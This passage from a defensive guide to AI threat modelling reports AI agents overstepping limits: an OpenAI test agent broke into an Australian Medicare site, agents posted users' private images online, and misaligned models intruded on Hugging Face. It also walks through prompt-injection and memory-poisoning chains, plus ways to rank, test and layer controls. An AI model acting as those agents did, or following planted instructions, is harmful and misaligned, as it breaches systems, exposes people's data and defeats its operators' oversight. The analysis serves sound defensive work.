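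Segal seems right about what was new, but the AI tool wasn't necessarily the most important step. The attackers also needed the engineer's computer to reach the tool, and the developer's credentials to steal the money. A scenario titled "AI tool hijacked" would leave out four months of preparation, and one titled "fake job interview" would leave out how the attackers got from an engineer's computer to the wallet team's.

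The public accounts leave out the condition that made the 20 October step possible. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* mentions a flaw in the AI tool but doesn't explain it. The tool might have had permission to run commands on other engineers' computers, or it might have followed instructions in text that the attackers planted. A company adapting the case to its own systems would have to find out what its internal AI tools can do to an engineer's computer and whose instructions they follow.

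## What is lost, and how much of it can be restored?

The Binance loss is easy to describe because the attackers took money. Incidents involving AI systems are usually harder, partly because people merge three separate things. The *technical effect* is what happened in the computer, such as somebody reading a file. The *damaged asset* is the thing of value that the effect reached, such as customer records. The *consequence* is the loss that followed, which could be people exposed to fraud, a service that stopped or a bill.

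The same technical effect can cause very different losses. If the accounts assistant sends a file to a stranger, the log entry may look the same whether the file contains the office holiday rota or the bank details of 400 suppliers.

### A break-in at a Medicare website

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had already failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare site's server without an account or password.

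OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. These are technical effects. The test file may be the most worrying, since it shows the agent could write to the server as well as read from it.

The damage to assets seems to have been modest. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the portal holds no private or financial data about individuals. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or credentials, deleted anything or kept its access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the evidence so far showed no broader compromise of the network, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian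 government health portal* (2026).

The consequences went well beyond the loss of data. The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and began to examine whether anyone had broken the law. Hardly any of this work depended on which files the agent had read. The incident would rank near the bottom of a list ordered by damage to the asset, but near the top of one ordered by press coverage. A scenario should record both that little confidential data was lost and that the government ran a large investigation at public expense.

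### Which assets are particular to AI systems?

Goyal and colleagues sort assets into data, business processes, products or services, cash and its equivalents, and physical assets. They advise against naming only a server or network device, because that rarely shows what the business could lose. "The model" is a poor entry for the same reason, and five more specific assets cover most of what people mean by it.

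| Asset | If someone copies it | If someone alters it | What restoration involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (also called parameters) | Others can run the model without permission | Every product that uses the model may behave wrongly | Reload a verified earlier copy |
| Training data | Private or licensed material gets out | Later models learn the wrong thing | Correct the data and retrain the affected models |
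| Stored memory | Past conversations get out | False facts or instructions return in later sessions | Find and delete the entries, or go back to an earlier copy |
| Agent credentials | An outsider can act as the agent | The agent loses access, or gains access it should not have | Revoke and replace them, then check what they opened |
| Correctness of answers | Does not apply | People act on wrong answers | Remove the cause, then trace the decisions that people based on the answers |

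The value of each asset depends on the deployment. A company that spent heavily on training its own model could lose its lead over competitors if someone copied the weights. An accounts department using a model that anyone can download would lose nothing if someone copied the weights, but if someone altered them, the model could still send payments to the wrong supplier.

Correct answers are easy to leave off the list of losses because nothing goes missing when they are damaged. After the Word attack that halved the figures in a quarterly report, the document still opened normally, and the loss would come later, when a manager relied on the wrong figures.

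Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel give a longer list in *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), with eight types of AI asset: inputs, outputs, details that explain an output, datasets, model parameters, the criteria for validating or monitoring a model, the results of that validation, and hyperparameters, which are settings such as the model's size or learning rate. Validation results are a useful addition because a report on where a model fails helps its developers but would also help an attacker choose where to begin.

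This list has no separate type for stored memory, which would probably count as an input because the system copies it into the context window. The list also omits credentials, but the method adds AI assets to a team's ordinary security analysis, which should already cover them.

The paper also replaces "compromised" with nine more precise descriptions of what an attacker can do to an asset. Four describe reading: the attacker can read all of the asset, read part of it, infer some of its properties, or observe only whether and how often the system uses it. Another four describe changing the asset, and the ninth covers availability.

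Control over one component usually gives weaker control over the whole. In the booking example, the dishonest customer can write anything in the ticket, but the ticket is only one part of the support agent's input. The customer can therefore *contribute* to the input and *influence* the output. Saying that the customer controls the agent would greatly overstate this power. Similarly, someone who can change the training dataset at will can still only influence the resulting model.

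### Should the author start from assets or from attacks?

Most methods for analysing threats to AI start from a known attack, perhaps one from MITRE's ATLAS. A team checks whether each step of the attack would work on its product. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call this top-down analysis and see two main problems with it. The team has to repeat the analysis for each new attack, and it needs to see inside every system the attack passes through, although outside companies often run some of them.

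Their own method works in the opposite direction, starting from the vulnerabilities that the team already knows about. For each one, the team records which AI assets an attacker could affect and to what extent. If a component comes from a supplier, the team writes down what it assumes about that component's security and why. When researchers publish a new attack, the team checks whether any recorded vulnerability would give an attacker the control that the attack requires.

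The booking company, for instance, might have recorded that any customer can add to the shared memory by filing a ticket. If someone then publishes a new attack that needs a false memory entry, the company already knows that an attacker could plant one. It might also have recorded its assumption that only the model's supplier can alter the weights. If the supplier reports a break-in, the company can find every conclusion that relied on that assumption.

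Starting from assets seems better for finding losses that no published attack has caused yet. It helps less with the rest of the scenario, because a list of assets doesn't include an actor or put the steps in order. It also depends on the team having already found the vulnerabilities. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues see the attack frameworks as a natural complement to their method, and anyone writing a scenario will usually need both.

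The Department of Energy recommends a third starting point, the potential impact, though it adds in its guide that attackers' techniques are useful for starting a discussion. Impact may be the easiest starting point for a small company. The booking company could ask a few hotels what would hurt them most in August. They would probably mention lost reservations before stolen guest lists, an answer the company would not have reached by starting from the lethal trifecta.

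### How to state a consequence

A usable statement of a loss includes who bears it, how long it lasts, and a range for its size. Risk registers often contain entries such as "Reputational damage: high", which provide none of these details.

Goyal and colleagues offer ten categories of loss as a checklist:

- the loss of personal data and the loss of proprietary data
- business interruption
- extortion and financial fraud
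- media fraud, such as the misuse of a company's logo
- investigating and resolving the incident
- replacing equipment that the attack destroyed
- security improvements after a breach
- reputational damage

They also separate primary losses, which the event causes directly, from secondary losses, which usually come from the reactions of people it harmed or provoked. At Services Australia, staff time spent confirming and repairing the weakness would be a primary loss, and any cost of new legislation would be secondary.

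In the checklist, the proprietary data category includes the cost of recovering an AI system from corrupted data, and the investigation category includes the cost of restoring data. Cleaning a poisoned memory fits both, so an author could easily count its cost twice.

The categories also measure what the business loses. When a guest arrives to find no room, the guest's loss appears in the booking company's figures only if the guest or the hotel sues, complains or goes elsewhere. If a scenario could injure people or expose their medical records, it should list their loss separately, whether or not the company pays for it.

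In an example from the Department of Energy's guide, an attacker floods a utility's payment website with traffic so that customers can't use it. The guide suggests estimating the lost revenue as a reduction of 20%, or $20 million. If those two figures describe the same loss, the utility's revenue over the period is $100 million, but the guide doesn't specify the period. The loss equals 73 days' revenue if the period is a year, or about six days' revenue if it is a month.

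Goyal and colleagues list lost revenue separately from delayed revenue. People who can't pay their electricity bill on Monday because the website is down still owe the money on Friday. The loss from a short outage is therefore probably much smaller than the payments the website missed, and most of it may be the cost of answering the telephone.

In a fuller version of the deleted hotel bookings example, again with invented figures, the bookings agent deletes 120 summer reservations and the guests receive no notice. If the hotel notices within an hour, the booking company restores the reservations from a backup and almost nothing is lost. If nobody notices for two weeks, the hotel may already have resold 40 to 80 of those rooms. Restoring the old reservations then creates double bookings, and the hotel has to move one guest for each, at an extra cost of perhaps $200 to $500 per guest.

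The entry might read: "After a two-week delay, the hotel pays $8,000 to $40,000 to rehouse guests over the summer; 40 to 80 parties lose the rooms they booked; the booking company pays for the investigation and may owe the hotel compensation." The range comes from two estimates, so a reviewer can see which one to improve. The backup is equally good in both versions of the story, but after two weeks it can no longer undo the harm.

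### What recovery involves for an agent

A threat scenario should describe recovery along with the consequence, because recovery largely determines how much of the loss remains. NIST's general security guidance, the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (2024), divides security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. "Respond" includes containing an incident and removing its cause, while "recover" includes restoring systems and confirming that they work.

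NIST's guide to incident response, Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3 (2025), organises its advice around the same six functions. The previous revision treated incident response as a separate cycle of preparation, detection, containment and review. The new one makes it part of ongoing risk management, which supports writing the recovery plan into the scenario before an incident. Neither document has a procedure for cleaning an agent's memory, so the booking company would have to work out its own version of six steps.

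1. **Stop the agent.** The company has to stop the support agent and the bookings agent, since both use the shared memory, and cancel any tasks that are waiting to run. It should keep a copy of the memory and the logs before it changes them.

2. **Revoke the credentials.** Stopping a program doesn't cancel a key that somebody has copied. The company should also end open sessions and withdraw the agent's permissions on connected services, such as the email provider.

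3. **Find and remove altered memory and indexed documents.** The false note about the rival's closure has to go, along with anything the agents wrote because of it. A search for the original wording would miss a later summary that put the claim differently. The ticket itself may also be in the search index, and deleting the original won't necessarily delete the indexed copy.

4. **Restore the data or an earlier model.** Here the company needs the reservations back. It would need an earlier model only if the false claim had got into training.

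5. **Test the result.** Staff could file a harmless ticket of the same kind and ask both agents about the rival hotel. They should also compare the restored reservations with the confirmations that guests received.

6. **Notify the people affected.** The rival hotel needs to know which reservations disappeared and for how long, so that it can look for double bookings.

The first three steps belong mostly to NIST's "respond" function and the next two to "recover". Notification belongs to both and often has to begin before the other steps are complete. The rival could stop selling the affected rooms as soon as it heard about the deletion.

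Some of the steps have to happen in order. If the company restored the reservations and restarted the agents before removing the note, the bookings agent could read that the rival was closing and delete everything again. Restoring the memory from a backup made after the ticket arrived can cause the same problem. The Cybersecurity Framework therefore calls for organisations to check a backup's integrity before restoring from it.

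### Why restarting the model may not help

A model's weights don't normally change when it reads a ticket. The false note is in the shared memory, outside the model. Restarting the model empties the current context window, but the next session can load the same note. Replacing the model with an older version or another company's model would also leave the note in place.

In one real example, CoSnitch, planted instructions could survive a change of password. Another is ZombieAgent, a ChatGPT flaw discovered by the security company Radware. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how attackers could use the memory feature to keep their access, and dates OpenAI's patch to December 2025. Its summary also mentions actual thefts, but software generated the summary, so that claim needs a better source. A patch closes the attacker's way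 in, but entries the attacker had already saved could remain in memory unless the patch also removes them.

Deleting the whole memory would be the surest remedy, but it would also discard every correct entry. In Sunil and colleagues' hospital study, correct entries made the attack fail most of the time, so an empty memory might be easier to poison again. Restoring a copy from before the attack loses less, if somebody can tell when the attack happened. If each entry records who or what supplied it, the company can delete just the ones from the dishonest customer.

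### The certificates that OpenAI replaced

In one 2026 case, it took a month to finish revoking a credential safely. In May, self-spreading malware called Mini Shai-Hulud got into packages of shared code that many developers use. SC Media puts the first wave at more than 170 packages, with a combined total of over 518 million downloads. The download count measures how popular the packages were, not how many computers the malware reached.

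Two of those computers belonged to OpenAI employees. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) explains that the malware came through TanStack, a common open-source library, and that the two machines had not yet received new settings that would have blocked the download. The attackers stole a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI found no evidence that they had accessed user data, altered its software or used the stolen credentials.

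OpenAI isolated the affected systems, ended user sessions, replaced all the credentials in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted code releases. The repositories also held signing certificates, which show a computer that an app comes from OpenAI. A criminal with one of these certificates could try to pass off a fake ChatGPT app as genuine, so the asset at risk was the public's ability to recognise OpenAI's software.

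On 13 May OpenAI announced that it was replacing the certificates, but it put off fully revoking the old one for Mac apps until 12 June. Earlier revocation could have stopped Mac users from installing the genuine apps or opening them for the first time. In the meantime, OpenAI relied on *notarisation*, a separate approval for each app that Apple's system also checks. OpenAI had arranged to block new approvals under the old certificate, so a Mac would refuse a fake app by default, though a user could override the refusal. OpenAI promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw signs of misuse.

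The delay looks reasonable, given that second check and the lack of any known misuse. But recovery can have consequences of its own, and here Mac users had to update their apps. GitHub's response to the second wave, known as Miasma, probably inconvenienced people too. According to SC Media, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories.

Removing an infected package may not end an attack like this. SC Media reports that the malware also exploited the configuration files of AI coding assistants, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor, which gave malicious code a way to keep running. A developer who deleted the package but left an altered configuration file in the project could be in the same position as the booking company with its false note.

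### Why disclosed data cannot be recalled

A backup can restore a deleted reservation, but it can't undo a disclosure. The harm comes from someone else having a copy, even if the owner still has the original, and deleting that copy from one website doesn't remove the copies people have already made. Recovery can only make the information less useful or help people protect themselves. A company can change a password and a supplier can open a new bank account, but people can't replace their face or their medical history.

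On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on public image-hosting sites, as Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) quotes the company's count of 53 "instances". OpenAI had not said whether any instance involved more than one image, according to Infostart's *Itt a baj, az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája privát felhasználói képeket töltött fel* (2026).

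The links were unlisted, so anyone who had one could open the image, but the images may not have appeared on a public page or in a search engine. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet* reports that OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people and did not disclose when the agents posted them. Without those two facts, nobody outside the company can estimate the harm or how long it lasted. The hosting sites had removed most of the images by the time of the announcement.

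OpenAI couldn't notify the owners of the images because it had removed the names, contact details and links to accounts before its agents received them. Infostart reports that the company can't restore those links. The images came from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to develop models. By contrast, after a 2025 breach at its supplier Mixpanel, OpenAI promised to notify every affected user individually.

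Removing the names was still sensible, because it made it harder for a stranger who found an image to learn whose it was. But the process described in these accounts deals with information attached to the image, so a photograph could still show a recognisable face or a letter with an address on it. A scenario for this kind of data should therefore not list "notify those affected" without checking that this is possible. One alternative would be to warn everyone whose settings allowed this use, although nearly all of them would be unaffected.

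OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the Hugging Face intrusion the most severe activity of this kind that the company has found in its models. This is fair for the technical effects, since the agents compromised a whole platform. But someone whose private photograph is still online might rank the two incidents differently, which is another reason to record who bears each loss.

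### How late notice added to the Medicare case

Australia could not begin its own recovery from the Medicare breach until it knew about it. The delay, which some accounts give as about three months, was 83 days and had two parts. The agent broke in on 19 June, and OpenAI had detected and documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to notify Services Australia, which it emailed on 10 September.

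ITPro reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Albanese said it had taken "way too long". He also objected that OpenAI had sent the notice to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. According to Information Age, staff first saw the email about a day and a half later, and nine days passed before it reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.

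Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the vulnerability existed, so it had been there for at least 88 days after the agent first used it. The agent wanted an answer about medical spending, but another attacker could have found the vulnerability in that time and might have been more interested in the server itself. A scenario should set separate time limits for detecting an incident and for notifying its victims, because the remedies are different. Better monitoring might have shortened the first 54 days, while a telephone call to the right person in August could have avoided most of the remaining delay.

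## Which controls would break the sequence?

OpenAI's agent had read the files long before OpenAI documented the Medicare break-in in August, so even an immediate telephone call could only have limited the harm. Preventing it would have required a control on an earlier step, such as restricting the test agent to a list of approved websites.

A control breaks a sequence only if it acts on a step that the sequence needs. The scenario's author should enter each control beside a step and record what it does there, whether it is already running, and who owns it. "The mail tool cannot send outside the company without approval" is far more useful than "We use guardrails", which contains none of this information. The mail control clearly belongs to the last step of the accounts inbox scenario, and a tester can check it by trying to get the assistant to email an outside address.

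| Step | Control | Effect | Status | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gang's text enters the context window | A filter blocks emails that seem to contain instructions for the assistant | Prevents some attempts | Running | Security team |
| The model treats the text as an instruction | Training teaches the model to ignore instructions in outside content | Prevents some attempts | Running | The model's developer |
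| The assistant opens other suppliers' invoices | The invoice search returns only the invoices of the supplier who sent the email | Prevents | Planned | Finance systems manager |
| The invoices leave the company | The mail tool holds outside messages until a clerk approves them | Prevents, unless the clerk makes a mistake | Running | Head of accounts |
| The invoices leave the company | The mail tool attaches at most three invoices a day for any one address | Limits | Planned | Head of accounts |
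| The invoices leave the company | An alert reports any message with several suppliers' invoices | Detects | Planned | Security team |

The three planned controls don't protect anybody yet, so they shouldn't lower the scenario's current rank. The owner column shows who can repair a control. If the model obeys a stranger's email, the company can complain to the developer, but it probably can't retrain the model. The alert needs an owner who can respond quickly, because it breaks the sequence only if somebody acts before the message leaves.

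### What the main families cover, and what they cost

Brodt and colleagues assess 21 kinds of control against the seven stages of their kill chain. They also rate how much each control restricts or slows the application, how hard it is to install, and how much work it takes to keep effective. Their ratings for seven of the main families of controls follow.

| Family | How it works | Main stage affected | Cost to usability | Installation effort | Upkeep |
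|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filters | Screen untrusted text for malicious instructions | Initial access | Low | Low | High |
| Model training | Teach the model to refuse harmful requests and give its developer's instructions priority | Privilege escalation | Low | High | Low to high, depending on the method |
| Separating instructions from data | Use one model for the user's request and another for untrusted text | Initial access | High | High | Medium |
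| Fixed plans | Settle the agent's steps before it reads untrusted text | Initial access | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Least-privilege tools | Give the agent only the tools that the current step needs | Lateral movement | Medium | High | Medium |
| User confirmation | Ask a person to approve important actions and additions to memory | Persistence; actions on objective | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Memory resets | Regularly clear the agent's stored state | Persistence | High | High | Low |

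The researchers ran no experiments, so these ratings are judgements based on published work, and the usability rating for filters looks too generous. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters on agents that used five different models. Even without an attack, two of the filters reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they also removed harmless text that the agents needed. The accounts assistant could easily have this problem. Genuine suppliers' emails usually request something, so a filter that blocked every request would also block most of the assistant's legitimate work.

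Training a model to resist attacks has little effect on ordinary use, but it only reduces the chance that an attack will succeed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, as a coding agent. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, a hundred would have succeeded about 99% of the time, so the model probably resisted some attacks no matter how often the testers tried.

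Separating instructions from data is the only one of these seven families that Brodt and colleagues class as prevention. In one version, the model that chooses the tools never sees the email, and the model that reads the email can't use any tools. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, a research system of this kind, completed 77% of its test tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injections it was meant to stop succeeded. But it used nearly three times as many tokens, and Ma and colleagues found that, on four of their five models, it reduced ordinary task completion more than any other defence they tested.

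Separation also doesn't ensure that the data is true. If the booking company's planning model checks whether the rival hotel is still open, the other model can accurately report the false claim in the dishonest customer's ticket that it has closed, even if the ticket contains no instruction.

Fixed plans work best when the user's request is precise. If a clerk asks for a summary of today's mail, the plan has no step for sending anything, and a stranger's email can't add one. An email can still affect details that a plan leaves open, such as which invoice to attach. The accounts assistant has to deal with whatever the mail asks for, so a fixed plan would leave almost everything open.

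Ma and colleagues found that open-ended requests, which leave the choice of action to outside content, are the most dangerous. A standard attack on an undefended agent using GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time with these requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two groups of more precise requests.

Brodt and colleagues list least-privilege tools under lateral movement because such tools limit how far an attack can spread. In the accounts inbox scenario, they could stop the theft itself, since an assistant that can't open other suppliers' invoices can't send them. Progent, a system that checks each use of a tool against fixed rules, cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% in its designers' tests. When Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small model, the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, which they treat as a single small-scale result.

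User confirmation makes the assistant less useful, because a clerk has to read every reply. It also works badly if the clerk starts approving replies without reading them. Schneider suggests increasing scrutiny automatically when staff approve more than 95% of requests, but a conscientious clerk could also exceed that threshold, because nearly all of the assistant's replies may be legitimate.

Memory resets shorten an attack without preventing it. A nightly reset would delete the false note about the rival hotel, but the bookings agent might already have read it that afternoon. In the accounts inbox scenario a reset would achieve nothing, because the theft doesn't depend on memory.

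The later stages have fewer controls. Brodt and colleagues found three against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance. The last gap may matter less than it appears, because reconnaissance by a malicious prompt would reveal little if the agent has few tools and files.

### Lowering a probability or removing a capability

The most important difference between these controls is whether they still work when the model does exactly what the attacker wants. The filter and the model's training only make a step less likely, and by then they have already failed. A mail tool that can send only to colleagues still works, because the model cannot use it to email anyone else.

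A control's name often doesn't show which kind it is. "Never email strangers" lowers a probability if it appears in the model's instructions and removes a capability if it is part of the mail tool's code. The approval rule partly does both, because the assistant can no longer send invoices out alone, but a clerk might still approve the message.

Narisetty and colleagues judge rules outside the model by an old standard in computer security, the *reference monitor*. This is a check that runs on every action, that an attacker can't alter, and that is small enough for people to verify. The mail rule would fail the first condition if the assistant also had a calendar tool that could send invitations to outside addresses. Rules written by a language model would be harder for people to verify.

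*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that even the most robust models tested can fail against a capable attacker who adapts. Ma and colleagues found that fixed limits on an agent's actions generally hold up better than filters against such attackers.

A scenario should give more weight to a control that removes a capability the attack needs. The Word attack that halved the figures in a quarterly report only needed Copilot to edit the draft, the task it was there for. Removing that ability would have protected the report, but the employee would then have had to write it without Copilot.

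### Two controls can fail together

Companies often put several controls on the same step in case one fails. Suppose that two filters each miss 10% of malicious emails. If their failures are independent, the second filter misses 10% of what the first one misses, and together they miss

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

But both filters may have trouble with the same emails, perhaps those that read like ordinary business requests. If the second filter misses 60% of what the first one misses, the pair misses

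0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, or 6%.

Out of 1,000 malicious emails, 60 would then reach the assistant, when the company expected 10.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a general formula for two controls that examine the same input. If the controls miss shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of the attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, together they miss

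*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

A correlation of about 0.56 between the two filters gives the 6%. If the correlation is zero, the second term is zero and the result is 1%.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured a similar effect on 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their failures had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. When Yang paired a judge with 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for known patterns, both missed only 1.3%, about what we would expect if their failures were independent.

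Improving one control may also add less protection than its individual score suggests. Yang added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule set's misses by 20%. But the rules and three judges together caught nothing new, because at least one judge had already caught each case the new rules caught.

No attacker in this study adapted to the controls, and Yang warns against applying the results to attackers who do. The fixed rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in one of the study's three sets, which covered areas the rules weren't written for. They did much worse on that set than on the other two. In a separate test on another group's cases, every control missed most of the dangerous actions, and the rules' failures overlapped more with the judges'.

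Schneider recommends at least two independent controls for every high-priority step. Yang's results suggest choosing two that work differently, such as a filter and a rule in the mail tool. Buying filters from two companies would probably help less, because both may rely on language models that misclassify the same email.

### Does a certified agent have the right controls?

A company may want to choose its controls from a recognised standard, so that an outside auditor can check them. AIUC-1, published by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is a standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. According to Schneider, it has about fifty requirements, and its certificate lasts one year, with new tests every quarter.

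OWASP's *AIUC-1* (May 2026) is a crosswalk, a table that links the requirements of the AIUC-1 standard to OWASP's top ten risks for AI agents, a separate list from the LLM Top 10. Readers can start from either a risk or a requirement.

The crosswalk labels each link primary if the requirement addresses the core of the risk, and secondary if it only supports other controls. Logging, for example, is primary for memory poisoning because a company can't easily detect a poisoned memory without records. It is secondary for goal hijacking, in which an attacker redirects the agent, because preventive controls matter more.

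Schneider quotes the crosswalk's warning that it "identifies relevance, not sufficiency". One requirement linked to supply chain risk covers checks on companies that supply AI models, but not on the author of a small tool that the agent uses, although a malicious tool could cause the same kind of attack.

The booking company could make a similar mistake. The July 2026 version of AIUC-1 includes signed messages between agents as optional evidence. If the company signed its agents' notes, the bookings agent could verify that the note about the rival hotel came from the support agent. It did, so the check would pass and the bookings agent would still delete the reservations. The company needs a control that also records which customer made the claim.

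OWASP identifies eight areas where the standard may need new or expanded requirements, including agent identity, supply chains and containment of running agents. Schneider finds that the July version at least partly fills several of these gaps but still doesn't require a switch that shuts down a compromised agent. A company could therefore pass an audit without being able to stop its bookings agent quickly.

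If the scenario needs a control that the standard doesn't require, Schneider advises recording why. Otherwise, someone may later remove the control to align the company's controls with the standard. The entry should also include the version of the standard, because its publisher revises it every quarter.

### What if one control fails?

In *what-if analysis*, the analyst assumes that one control has failed and follows the attack from there. Schneider asks what happens if someone bypasses or misconfigures the control, or if the attacker knows about it and adapts.

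In the earlier invented figures, the fraud gang had a 4% chance of success per attempt when the assistant could send messages without approval. If the company now requires approval, and a clerk wrongly approves one in ten of the messages carrying stolen invoices, the chance falls to 0.5%. The author can then remove each control in turn.

| What fails | Past the filter × model obeys × invoices opened × message sent | Chance per attempt |
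|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.5% |
| The filter lets every email through | 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 1% |
| The model obeys every malicious email | 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 2.5% |
| The mail tool stops asking for approval | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 4% |
| The filter and the model both fail | 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 5% |

The company depends most on the approval rule, which relies on a clerk's attention. The last row matters because one well-disguised email could defeat both the filter and the model, and an author who removes only one control at a time would miss that possibility. The second row is less certain than it looks because the model's 0.2 applies to emails that got past the filter, and the model might respond differently to those the filter would have stopped.

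The planned limit on the invoice search would reduce every row to zero for as long as it worked. The search would return only the sender's own invoices. But if the gang forged a supplier's address, the search would release that supplier's invoices, and the approval rule would again be the main protection. The company should therefore have the search verify the sender before relying on the limit.

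Schneider applies the same method to outside tools. When a company approves a tool, it can store a digital fingerprint of the tool's description and check it at every use. If an attacker later breaks into the supplier's server and changes the description, the fingerprint no longer matches and the company can block the tool, but it still matches if the attacker changes only what the tool does. The company then has to rely on isolation, limits to the tool's credentials and network access, and monitoring of its behaviour, so these controls have to be strong enough without the fingerprint check.

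## What evidence shows that the attack works and would be noticed?

The fraud gang's 4% chance per attempt and the clerk's one-in-ten rate of wrongly approving messages are invented figures. To use such figures in a real scenario, a company needs evidence that the attack's steps work and that they would leave a trace.

A scenario needs evidence that the attack works and evidence that it would be noticed, because neither establishes the other. If a test shows that a stranger's email can get invoices out of the accounts assistant, the company still doesn't know whether anyone would notice within an hour or within a year, and the size of the loss may depend on that. Good logs with no sign of theft could mean that the attack is impossible or that nobody has tried it yet.

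### Four grounds for believing that an attack works

The table runs from the weakest ground to the strongest.

| Ground | Example for the accounts assistant | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Argument from design | The assistant reads strangers' emails and can send files, so a stranger could probably get it to send one | Whether the model obeys and the later steps work |
| Demonstration on a similar system | Researchers used an email to get private data out of Copilot | Whether this assistant's model, tools and filters behave the same way |
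| Test on this system | Staff send harmless test emails to a copy of the assistant that holds fake invoices | Whether real attackers would try, and whether they would do better than the testers |
| Recorded incident | The company discovers that a stranger has obtained invoices this way | How often it will happen again, and whether later repairs work |

The last row assumes that the incident happened on this system. An incident at another company proves that somebody wanted to carry out the attack, which no test can prove. But it is little better than a demonstration on a similar system as evidence that the steps work on this one.

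Reasoning from a system's design can give strong grounds for ruling out an attack, although it is weak grounds for saying that one works. The help-page chatbot has no tools, so nobody has to test whether it can email a file.

The author should record the grounds for each step separately. The company can check in the settings that the assistant is allowed to open other suppliers' invoices, but it may only be guessing how often a clerk would approve a bad message. If the entry just reads "tested", readers may trust the guess as much as the setting.

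### Maturity grades in ATLAS

MITRE added a similar scale to its ATLAS catalogue in September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three grades of *maturity*:

- *Feasible*: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated*: the technique has worked in a red team exercise, in which testers play the attackers, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- *Realized*: a threat actor has used the technique in a real incident.

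Each grade applies to a technique in general. Even a grade of "realized" usually counts as no more than the second ground in the table for a particular company, because the incident happened to someone else.

The grades also reflect what people have recorded more than how hard a technique is. In the July 2026 release, MITRE grades collecting public AI models, data and software as realized, searching preprint repositories as demonstrated, and searching journals and conference proceedings as only feasible, although an attacker can clearly read a journal. A single incident is enough for the highest grade, "realized", so that grade doesn't show whether attackers use a technique every day or used it once years ago.

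*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents the new maturity filter on MITRE's website as a way to prioritise emerging and mature threats. In a study of OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on its users' own systems, MITRE (2026) went further and used maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood". Ranking threats by maturity is reasonable for a first pass through a long list, but it could mislead the owner of one system. The OpenClaw study grades stealing data through an agent's tools as realized, and destroying data through them as demonstrated. By those grades, the booking company would rank stolen guest lists above deleted bookings, even if its agent could delete bookings and had no access to guest lists.

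### Threat snapshots

A company can get stronger evidence by testing the step it is least sure about, which is often whether the model follows the attacker's instructions. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) shows how to test this without building the whole agent, using a *threat snapshot* that reproduces a single call to the model at the moment the attacker's text reaches it. This works because the model keeps nothing between calls and receives everything it needs in the context window.

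A snapshot describes the agent, its progress in the task, and the full context window as it would be without an attack. It also includes the attacker's objective and channel, a rule for inserting the attack text, and a rule for scoring the model's output from 0 to 1. In one of the study's snapshots, a travel assistant is planning a week in Armenia after reading several web pages. The attacker controls one of the pages and wants a phishing link in the itinerary, so the score depends on whether the link appears.

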